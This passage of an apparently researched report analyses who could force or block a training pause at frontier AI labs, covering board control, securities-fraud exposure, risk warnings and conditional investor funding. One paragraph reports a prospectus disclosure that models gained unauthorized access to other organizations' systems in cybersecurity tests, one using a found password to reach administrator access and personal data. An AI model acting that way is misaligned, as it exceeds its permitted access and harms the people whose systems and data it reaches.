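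The founders would still have a lot of practical power. The board could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but it couldn't keep him off the board while the Founder LLC wanted him there. Many employees might also leave with the founders, or threaten to. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's employees also have votes of their own.

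If the trust's fourth seat is still vacant, the founders could win much sooner. The vote on the pause would be tied three to three, and Dario Amodei could break the tie against it if the listing charter kept the old tie-breaking rule.

### The founders want a pause and the trust's directors refuse

The founders can act first because they run the company. Dario Amodei could stop a training run before telling the board. The trust's four directors could then vote to restart it and, if he refused, appoint another chief executive.

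On a full board, the trust's directors would therefore block the pause at first. The founders' best response would be to go to the trustees, who could remove the reluctant directors and elect others who favored a pause. The trustees wouldn't need approval from the public stockholders. If the trustees sided with their directors, the founders would again need the employees' support.

With one of the trust's seats empty, a tie-breaking vote for the chief executive would let the founders maintain the pause. Even without that vote, a board that wanted to restart would need engineers and executives willing to do the work. The PBC safe harbor would probably protect directors who insisted on a restart.

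### Public stockholders want to reverse a pause

Public stockholders would lose a vote against the directors. Even if every holder of Class A stock voted together, they would have 49.9% of the general vote, and that vote fills only three seats. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The Class A holders would gain influence if the founders disagreed. For example, if three founders supported the pause, three opposed it and one abstained, the Class F share would follow the Class A votes, so the Class A holders could choose three directors. The trust's four directors could still keep the pause in place.

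Investors could also sue, since about $2 million of stock meets the PBC threshold, but the directors would have the safe harbor described earlier. Investors might put more pressure on the company by selling their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It would also reduce the value of the stock held by employees, whose support the founders would need to overrule the trust.

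Public stockholders who wanted Anthropic to pause would face the same obstacles.

### The lesson from Ben & Jerry's

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter argue that independent guardians of a company's mission, such as this trust, can harm both the company's investors and the mission itself.

Their example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by restricting or selling their investments in Unilever. The following year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, and the independent board sued. Unilever's investors had borne the cost of the dispute, but the licensee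 kept selling the ice cream in the occupied territories.

A similar conflict at an AI lab might begin with a pause that investors considered pointless. The guardians wouldn't lose money if they were wrong, and investors who expected such conflicts might give the lab less money for safety research as well as products.

Fortune (2026) reported in June, almost six months before the listing, that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of its investors could end the trust's control. If the override now depends on the founders and employees, it protects outside investors much less than Fried and Reiter assumed. The founders may be more patient than an investment fund, but they can still have reasons to object to a pause, including pride in the company and the value of their stock.

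There are three good replies to the paper. An override is most dangerous to the mission when a pause is expensive, because that is when investors have the strongest reason to use it. A product boycott is also a poor guide to the stakes, because a guardian who wrongly stops ice cream sales costs the company some revenue, while one who wrongly allows the release of a dangerous model could expose people outside the company to enormous harm. Finally, Anthropic's trustees have less direct power than the comparison suggests, since they can only choose directors, who must also consider stockholders' interests.

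Other critics have the opposite worry. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic's trust and board as weak, opaque and open to influence from investors, and questioned how the company would ever decide to stop building larger models. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement yet, because the trust hasn't publicly forced the company to give up anything significant.

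### The promise Anthropic changed

Anthropic used to have published conditions for a pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. A 2024 version included an exception under which Anthropic might accept weaker safeguards if a rival had reached the same capability without adequate protection.

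Version 3, published in February 2026, went much further by separating what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moving many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

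Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate AI, and that it thought it couldn't meet some of the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, told *TIME* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if its competitors were racing ahead.

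Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, understood the reasoning but worried that without a fixed threshold to make a company stop and think, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that the new conditions are easy to avoid, because a company slightly behind its rivals has no duty under them to slow down, however dangerous its own model is.

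The change also means that directors would usually have to defend a voluntary pause as their own judgment, though nothing in version 3 forbids one. Under the old policy, they could have pointed to a published rule, as OpenAI's directors could in August 2026. A stockholder could now quote Anthropic's argument that a lone pause might make the world less safe, and claim that the directors had served neither investors nor the public. The PBC safe harbor should still protect the directors if they had considered that argument and had reasons for rejecting it.

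### What investors heard about slowing down alone

The prospectus is consistent with the new policy. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. Among its pacing proposals, he found only one that Anthropic would carry out whatever its competitors did, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

He also identified a strong commercial reason for Anthropic to keep training. Its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. On this account, a long training pause could slow the development of every later model.

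Mowshowitz was reading the October version of the prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 3 November that Anthropic had added new text on AI safety in an amended filing. Neither version takes away the board's power to order a pause on its own. But investors who paid $83 a share had little reason to expect the board to use that power, and directors who used it would have to explain what had changed.

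## Do warnings to investors protect a lab that pauses?

A warning can defeat a claim that a lab misled its investors, but it doesn't change what the directors owe them. OpenAI used to have both a warning and a contract that put its mission ahead of profit. The contract protected OpenAI much more than the warning did, but OpenAI gave up the broadest part of that protection in October 2025. At a listed company such as Anthropic, investors could bring a securities suit over a pause, and the warnings in the prospectus would matter a great deal.

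### OpenAI's "donation" warning

Before the restructuring, investors in OpenAI's for-profit business put their money into OpenAI Global, LLC, a limited liability company. OpenAI advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that they could lose all of it and that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI displayed this warning on its website, according to Heise's *Investments are donations*.

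Under other terms in the same notice, the company's duty to its mission and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company had no obligation to make a profit, and it could spend all its cash flow on research without owing investors anything. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quoted the precedence clause from the LLC's operating agreement, the contract that governs the company and its investors. OpenAI hadn't published the whole agreement, but it stated on its website that every investor and employee was subject to it.

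The donation sentence disclosed a risk, so an investor who had read it would struggle to claim that OpenAI had promised a safe return. But an investor who accepts the risk of losing money hasn't agreed that managers may sacrifice it on purpose.

The precedence clause did give the managers that permission. Suppose OpenAI had paused training for six months in 2024, at a cost of $3 billion, purely to protect the public. Minutes recording that reason would be evidence of bad faith in an ordinary corporation, but at OpenAI they would have shown that the managers were doing what the investors had agreed to.

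### Why an LLC could change its managers' duties

Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act lets an operating agreement expand, restrict or eliminate the managers' fiduciary duties. The legislature wanted to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract, on the theory that people who form an LLC can bargain for whatever protection they want. If the agreement doesn't mention these duties, managers owe roughly the same ones as corporate directors.

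An ordinary corporation has much less freedom, because its charter can't release directors from the duty of loyalty. Meta couldn't have copied OpenAI's clause into its charter and then treated its stockholders' money as a donation.

OpenAI redirected its managers' duties instead of simply abolishing them. Not For Private Gain explained that the LLC had changed its duties by contract to match those of the nonprofit, which managed it. The attorneys general could therefore enforce the mission through the nonprofit's board. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, called the arrangement "very carefully structured" to protect the nonprofit's control, in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*

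The Act doesn't let an LLC agreement waive the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, under which a court fills a gap in a contract with what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought about it. An agreement can limit managers' liability for almost anything, but not for a bad-faith violation of that covenant. If OpenAI's managers had invented a safety scare to buy out investors cheaply, the investors could have argued that nobody would have agreed to that. They would have had little chance of using the covenant to challenge an honest pause, because OpenAI's agreement already dealt with conflicts between the mission and profit.

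Federal law also limits how much these warnings can protect a lab, because investors cannot waive their rights under the securities statutes in advance. OpenAI could still be liable for lying to investors, however bluntly it described their investment as a donation.

### The test in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, Reuters reported that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board. The investors feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars if the company collapsed.

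Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that the investors would have a weak case even if they found a way to sue, because the law lets companies make business decisions that backfire. He also thought the LLC structure might further protect the nonprofit's directors. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut thought employees had more leverage over the board than investors did. No investor appears to have sued.

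Myers was right about the employees. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. Many were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing capacity. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company that could no longer build anything.

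The operating agreement protected the board's right to decide, but employees were still free to leave. A board that ordered a pause could face the same problem. It would be in a stronger position if it kept the chief executive and explained its reasons. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023 and largely failed to explain why. Many researchers might support a pause based on evidence they had seen themselves.

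The reversal also raised doubts about the nonprofit. The consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general in a letter to investigate whether the nonprofit was still operating in line with its purpose. It noted that the attorney general could seek to dissolve a nonprofit that wasn't.

### What survived the restructuring

OpenAI's investors used to hold interests in an LLC whose general duty was to put the mission before profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with equity in OpenAI Group PBC now owns "the same type of traditional stock". That page no longer includes the donation warning.

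On most questions, the company's directors now have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The nonprofit's power to dismiss them doesn't change this because, as *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* pointed out, directors keep the same legal duties while in office. Investors had reason to welcome the weaker commitment to the mission. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, had told Transformer that removing the nonprofit's control would significantly increase OpenAI's value to them.

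A clause still bars the directors of OpenAI Group from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026) described such decisions as the "narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring". If the clause is valid, a pause to repair a dangerous model therefore has much the same protection as before. A decision to give up profit for another part of the mission, such as sharing AI's benefits more widely, no longer has that protection.

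OpenAI could put the donation warning back into its documents if it sells shares to the public. That would help it answer investors who claimed to have expected an ordinary technology company, but it wouldn't restore the old contract.

### How a pause could lead to a securities suit

Suppose a listed lab tells investors in January that its next model is on schedule for May, although its executives have already decided to stop training. The lab announces the pause in April and its shares fall by 20%. People who bought shares between January and April could bring a class action, arguing that they paid too much because the lab hid its decision.

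To sue for securities fraud over a pause, investors have to find a false or misleading statement. The US Supreme Court held in *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977) that mismanagement alone isn't securities fraud, so it isn't enough to argue that the pause was a bad decision. Investors who find such a statement can avoid most of the obstacles that protect directors in corporate law. They don't have to ask the board to sue, and someone with a single share can bring the case. The business judgment rule and the PBC safe harbor don't apply, and an exculpation clause doesn't block damages.

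Investors would mainly sue under two provisions. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement for a share offering, which includes the prospectus. Rule 10b-5, made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers fraud in connection with buying or selling shares more generally.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | In the registration statement, when it took effect | In almost any communication, including interviews and quarterly reports |
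| Possible defendants | The company, its directors, the officers who signed, and the underwriters | Whoever made the statement |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company; the others can escape by proving reasonable care | The speaker lied or was reckless about the truth |
| Reliance | Investors usually don't have to prove it | Investors must prove it, but courts can presume it if the shares trade in an efficient market |
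| Cause of the loss | Defendants can subtract losses they prove had other causes | Investors must show that the deception caused their loss |

Under both provisions, the misleading fact must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 10% chance of stopping all frontier training for a year could easily be material to a company that depends on its next model, while a near-certain two-day halt to one experiment probably wouldn't be.

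Section 11 matters most to a company that has just sold shares. Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). If the shares were trading at $60 when investors sued, the basic claim would be $23 a share, or $22.5 billion if it covered every share in the offering. Someone who had paid $97 on the first day could claim only $23, because the law caps the starting price at the offering price.

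That is the maximum, and a pause alone wouldn't bring investors close to it. They would also need to show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing shares gets harder once employees and early investors sell older shares on the same exchange.

Timing is an even bigger problem for investors. Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, so a court would ask whether it was misleading on that day. If the board honestly changed its mind the following March, that wouldn't make the statement false. Investors would need evidence that by 18 November Anthropic already had an undisclosed plan to pause, or had left out facts that made a pause likely.

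Meta and Alphabet sold their first shares to the public long ago, so a suit over a pause would normally rely on Rule 10b-5. The complaint would have to allege facts that create a strong inference of fraud, and investors generally can't demand internal documents until it survives a motion to dismiss. Companies often settle cases that survive that motion.

OpenAI's current investors could also sue under Rule 10b-5, which covers private share sales. But the shares don't trade on an efficient market, so a court wouldn't presume that investors relied on a misstatement. Each investor would have to prove that a particular statement influenced their decision to invest.

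### When warnings help

Investors can't easily claim that a company deceived them about a risk it had warned them about. If a lab tells investors it may delay a profitable model for safety reasons and later does so, it has a good answer to the claim that they expected it to release every model on time.

Courts apply this reasoning to forecasts through the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings about what could go wrong can keep an accompanying forecast from being misleading. Congress created a similar safe harbor in 1995, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic would therefore have to rely on the court-made doctrine for forecasts in its IPO prospectus, but it could use the safe harbor for many later forecasts.

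To protect a lab that pauses, a warning has to describe the risk that caused investors' losses. A general statement such as "Our business involves risks" would offer very little protection. The lab would be much better protected if it had said, "We may stop training our most capable model for months, even if competitors continue," although that could also scare off some investors.

### When warnings fail

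A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Google discovered in March 2018 that a software flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that privacy problems *could* harm the business, and after the discovery it told them in two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. Alphabet's share price fell that October after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed investors' main claims to proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

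The same court took a similar view in 2023, in a case about the misuse of Facebook users' data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without settling the question. Some other courts have been more lenient, reasoning that everyone understands risk factors to be about the future. A lab based in San Francisco can't count on that leniency, because a suit there would come under the stricter court.

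The risky period for a lab is between deciding to pause and announcing it. OpenAI announced its August 2026 halt only after the halt had ended. If a listed company did the same, its silence wouldn't automatically be fraud, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that Rule 10b-5 doesn't cover pure omissions. But during the halt, the company couldn't legally tell analysts that training was going to plan, or file a report describing a pause as only a possibility. Executives who knew about a material halt also couldn't legally sell their shares until it became public.

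A warning also doesn't protect a company that has promised to be careful and then isn't. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and cited its low accident rate. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, and investors alleged that the company had hidden a poor safety record. The case settled for $265 million. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague slogans such as "we care about safety", but they are less likely to dismiss claims based on specific statements about safety practices.

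Unlike Massey, a lab that keeps a published promise to pause has done what it told investors it would do, even if they dislike the cost.

Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause would have been specific enough to cause legal trouble if the company had kept it in force and ignored it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* called it the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. Anthropic removed it in February 2026, nine months before the November share sale, so people who bought shares in that sale would find it hard to claim that the commitment had misled them.

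### Ninety pages of risks

Anthropic's prospectus has an unusually long risk section. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

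Several passages concern safety measures that could cost investors money. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning that the regulation and industry standards Anthropic supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models" or otherwise hold back the company's growth. Another passage describes the possible harm as slower growth "relative to competitors".

These warnings would be very useful if Anthropic paused under a new law or an industry-wide standard. They would be less useful if it chose to pause alone, because a plaintiff could argue that they describe rules that also apply to other developers. The plaintiff could also cite Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone.

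Anthropic could respond by pointing to the cover of the same document, where it tells buyers about its duty to balance their interests with the public's. A reasonable buyer should conclude that the board may sometimes choose a less profitable course. And if Anthropic expected in November to move only with the rest of the industry, its statement of that plan was true when made, even if events later changed the plan.

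The prospectus also warns of the opposite danger, that Anthropic won't be cautious enough. In a passage Mills quoted, it says the company's models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. An investor who had read this would have little reason to be surprised if Anthropic paused to let its safety work catch up.

Anthropic seems to have avoided Alphabet's mistake in at least two places. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". According to Mills, the company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information.

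Anthropic also updated the warnings on 2 November, Rijo reported, to say that it might "imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Crossing that threshold could trigger additional safety rules. Buyers therefore knew more than two weeks before the sale that those rules might soon apply. But if it emerged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 18 November, the word "imminently" would become a problem for the company, because it described the crossing as still to come.

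In a passage quoted by Lansing, Anthropic warned that regilators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". The disclosures also do little for anyone who isn't buying shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticized the prospectus for including little about the risks to everyone else.

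Anthropic can't rely on the November warnings indefinitely. As a listed company, it has to report any material changes to its risk factors every quarter. If its safety staff recommend a long pause, the lawyers preparing the next report will need to know, even if the board hasn't yet decided what to do.

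## Can investors withhold money from a lab that pauses, or veto the pause?

Investors can withhold money they have promised but not yet paid if a pause makes the lab miss a condition in the funding contract. They are much less likely to have a veto over the pause. Standard venture capital terms let investors block certain financial and structural decisions, which may include leaving the business altogether but don't include stopping a training run.

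### How conditional funding works

At signing, the investor and the lab agree on a price and on the conditions for each payment. The investor usually pays the first installment, or tranche, soon afterwards and receives shares for it. The remaining tranches follow on set dates or when the lab meets further conditions, such as a revenue target.

Even a tranche with a fixed date normally has closing conditions. For example, the lab's statements in the contract must still be true, and no court order can be blocking the deal. Some contracts also let the investor refuse to pay if something has badly damaged the business.

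A lab that misses a milestone condition hasn't necessarily broken the contract. It owes damages only if it also promised to reach the milestone or make reasonable efforts to do so. A deliberate pause could break a promise of reasonable efforts unless the contract makes an exception for safety.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic were promised

The Japanese investment group SoftBank and the cloud companies Amazon and Google have made the best-documented conditional commitments.

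| Commitment | Total | First payment | Condition for the rest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank to OpenAI, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, including $10 billion from co-investors | $10 billion | Restructuring by a deadline, or OpenAI would get only $10 billion more | Condition met; SoftBank finished paying in December 2025 |
| SoftBank to OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion | $10 billion | Two set dates, plus unpublished closing conditions | Paid in full |
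| Amazon to OpenAI, February 2026 | $50 billion | $15 billion | A stock market listing or an unpublished milestone | Paid in full, although neither had happened |
| Amazon to Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion | $5 billion | Commercial milestones, with unpublished figures | $15 billion still available on 30 June 2026 |
| Google to Anthropic | Up to $30 billion | Not clear from public reports | Revenue targets, with unpublished figures | Not clear from public reports |

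#### SoftBank and OpenAI

The size of SoftBank's second payment under the 2025 deal depended on OpenAI's corporate structure. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances, and $10 billion otherwise. Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

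Fortune (2025) noted that this gave OpenAI an incentive to restructure quickly. The company was negotiating with two attorneys general who wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, so a long dispute could have been very expensive. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). A training pause that year wouldn't have affected the condition.

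SoftBank's next commitment depended mainly on fixed dates. In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), SoftBank promised $10 billion on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, subject to "customary closing conditions" that it didn't list. The Chinese news site 新浪网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) that all three payments arrived on schedule. The last one came on the day OpenAI's eleven-day pause ended.

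A year-long pause would be a harder case if the closing conditions let an investor withdraw after a "material adverse change". Delaware courts rarely find that such a change has occurred. In *Hexion v. Huntsman*, a 2008 merger dispute, the Court of Chancery looked for damage to earnings that would last years rather than months. A temporary pause might not qualify, but the loss of the lab's market position could.

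The investor also needs to have the money. SoftBank borrowed all $10 billion of its July payment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). If a long pause made lenders unwilling to fund an investor, the lab might have a good legal claim to an unpaid tranche but not receive the cash when it needed it.

#### Amazon and OpenAI

When the deal was announced, OpenAI said only that Amazon's last $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that Amazon could pay at any time, but would have to pay within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event". The companies blacked out the definition of that event. A stock market listing by OpenAI would also oblige Amazon to pay, though no sooner than five business days after OpenAI published its registration document.

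The commitment was due to expire on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended. The companies haven't published the terms for ending that agreement. Either side could ask a court to order the other to perform, and the contract capped damages at the unpaid amount.

Amazon paid the $35 billion without waiting for either trigger. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* relayed a *Financial Times* report that described the unpublished milestone as a major AI breakthrough. If that is right, a training pause could have directly delayed the milestone.

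The early payment shows that an investor can overlook an unmet condition if it still wants the shares. But Amazon was backing a fast-growing lab, and it agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, which allowed Amazon to supply more cloud services. An investor might be much less willing to overlook a condition for a lab that had stopped training.

#### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

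Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026, it promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones (Smalera, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). By the end of June, Amazon had paid $5 billion of the additional $20 billion, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). It isn't clear whether Anthropic had met a milestone or Amazon had paid early.

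Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic withheld the targets for both, so outsiders can't calculate how long a pause would have to last before Anthropic missed one.

A pause would affect the two kinds of target differently. Withdrawing a popular model would reduce revenue immediately, but might not affect a capacity target if the lab kept taking delivery of chips. Cancelling chip orders could cause the lab to miss a capacity target without immediately reducing revenue. Because these investors also sell computing services, a lab that cut its orders could upset them both as investors and as suppliers.

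Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing price. Using it would reduce the funding available under the linked agreement. Anthropic's filing hadn't reported any purchase by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). On these figures, Anthropic could still receive at most $45 billion from the two commitments.

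A funder can also charge a higher interest rate instead of withholding money. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for computing equipment. Rijo found that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add $400 million in interest in the first year. Anthropic can't draw the financing as cash, so it couldn't use it to pay staff during a pause.

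### When a year's pause misses a milestone

Suppose an investor promises a lab $20 billion, with $5 billion paid at signing and the other $15 billion due if the lab's annual revenue reaches $60 billion by 31 December 2028, when the commitment expires. The lab expects to reach the target in June 2028. It then stops training and releasing new models for a year, and its revenue growth also stalls for a year.

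The lab now reaches $60 billion in June 2029, six months too late. The investor doesn't pay the $15 billion and won't owe it later. The lab keeps the first $5 billion, and the investor keeps the shares it bought with that money. Even if the lab paused for a good reason, it can't demand extra time unless the contract allows it.

If the commitment lasted until the end of 2029, the lab would still get the $15 billion, but a year late. Borrowing that amount for the year at 9% would cost $1.35 billion in interest. The commitment's expiry date could therefore determine whether the lab loses the $15 billion or only pays interest.

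After the commitment expired, the investor could offer the same $15 billion on worse terms, such as a lower valuation. If the lab was valued at $500 billion before the investment, $15 billion would buy about 2.9% of it. At $300 billion, the same money would buy about 4.8%, so existing stockholders would give up more of the company.

A lab could protect itself by negotiating a clause that extends the deadline by the length of any safety pause. In this example, that clause would save the whole tranche. The investor would reasonably worry that the lab might call an ordinary engineering delay a safety pause, and might therefore insist on a maximum extension or confirmation from an outside evaluator. None of the published terms described here includes such a clause, although the redacted passages could contain one.

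### What preferred stockholders can veto

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which gives them rights that common stockholders don't have. SoftBank's 2025 terms, for instance, included a "1x liquidation preference". If the company is sold or closed, investors with this right get back what they paid before common stockholders receive anything.

Preferred stock also usually comes with protective provisions, which require investors' consent before the company takes certain actions. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American industry group, publishes a model charter that many lawyers use as a starting point. Its list covers:

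- dissolving or selling the company;
- changing the charter in a way that harms the preferred stock;
- issuing new shares that rank equally with it or above it;
- paying dividends or buying back shares;
- borrowing more than an agreed amount;
- changing the size of the board.

This list doesn't include stopping a training run, holding back a finished model or withdrawing an existing one. A court is unlikely to interpret the wording to cover them, because Delaware judges read the special rights of preferred stock strictly.

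Delaware courts read investors' veto rights strictly, as *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002) shows. The venture capital firm Benchmark had invested in Juniper, a credit card company, and had a veto over charter changes that harmed its preferred stock. When Juniper needed more money, it merged with its own subsidiary to create shares that ranked above Benchmark's. The Court of Chancery refused to stop the deal because the veto didn't clearly cover mergers. Lawyers have since added mergers to the standard wording, and an investor who wanted a veto over training would have to mention training just as explicitly.

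An exit from frontier AI is more likely than a temporary pause to need consent. The NVCA's model investors' rights agreement has an optional list of decisions that require approval from a director chosen by the preferred stockholders. The list includes leaving the company's current line of business and dismissing senior executives. A lab that paused training for six months but still sold its models wouldn't be leaving its line of business, but one that halted indefinitely might be. The director would also owe fiduciary duties to the corporation, so they couldn't lawfully refuse consent just to help the investor who chose them.

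Protective provisions may cause more trouble after a pause has begun. If a lab ran short of cash after a year, a rescue investor might demand shares that ranked above everyone else's, or the board might want to borrow. Existing preferred stockholders could refuse consent to either until the lab agreed to restart, which would make the pause impossible to finance even though they hadn't vetoed it.

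#### The labs' own terms

Before its listing, Anthropic's charter was largely standard apart from the provisions about its trust. Amazon's 2026 investments were in non-voting shares, which gave Amazon less influence than ordinary preferred stock would have. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* described this arrangement as the established way for a large cloud company to share in a lab's success without controlling it.

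OpenAI's investors can't use the NVCA's list of actions that need approval from investors' directors in its usual form, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. But OpenAI hasn't published all its agreements with investors, and a 2024 Delaware law confirms that a corporation can give stockholders a veto by contract as well as in its charter. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that investors hold an unpublished veto over some kinds of pause.

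### Can investors demand their money back?

Some preferred stock comes with a redemption right, which lets investors make the company buy back their shares after a set date, often five years after the investment. Venture capital investors seldom negotiate for this right, and SoftBank's announcements about OpenAI don't mention one. If a lab had granted one, a long pause could lead investors to demand cash just as the lab's income was falling.

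*SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010) limits what investors could take. SV Investment Partners and related funds had bought most of a $26.6 million issue of preferred stock in ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy. The charter required the company to redeem the stock out of "funds legally available". ThoughtWorks redeemed only about $4.1 million of it over several years, while the amount it owed grew to about $67 million. The investors argued that the company had to pay because its assets were worth far more than its debts.

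Vice Chancellor Laster disagreed. He reasoned that a company could have valuable assets but no cash to spend, and that it couldn't redeem shares if doing so would make it insolvent. He deferred to the board's judgment about how much the company could afford because the investors hadn't shown that the directors had acted in bad faith or used unreliable methods. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2011.

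Suppose a paused lab has $30 billion in cash and no other source of funds. It needs $25 billion for computing bills over the next year, and investors demand $20 billion for their shares. Under *ThoughtWorks*, the board could keep the $25 billion and pay the investors no more than $5 billion. The investors would keep their claim to the rest, and a well-drafted charter might add interest or give them more board seats until the lab paid.

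Directors can also be sued for redeeming investors' shares too eagerly. In *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding* (2017), the private equity firm Oak Hill had put $150 million into an internet company's preferred stock and later gained control of the company. The company sold businesses and saved cash instead of investing in growth, then used the cash to redeem Oak Hill's shares. A founder's trust sued on behalf of the common stockholders.

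Laster refused to dismiss the main claims. He held that directors must consider the company's long-term value for its common stockholders even when a contract requires the company to redeem preferred stock. Breaking the contract and paying damages might sometimes serve the company better. Because Oak Hill controlled the company and most of the directors had conflicts of interest, the defendants had to prove that they had acted fairly. They proved it at trial, and Laster ruled for them in 2020.

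This reasoning would help directors resist an investor who wanted a lab to end a pause or sell its research division to fund a redemption. But it could also be used to challenge a pause. If directors chosen by a controlling investor stopped an expensive training run shortly before that investor's redemption date, common stockholders could argue that safety was an excuse for saving cash, much as the founder's trust argued about ODN's sales. The PBC safe harbor wouldn't protect directors with that conflict of interest. Minutes showing that safety staff asked for the pause and independent directors approved it would make the accusation much harder to prove.

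### What changes when a lab lists its shares

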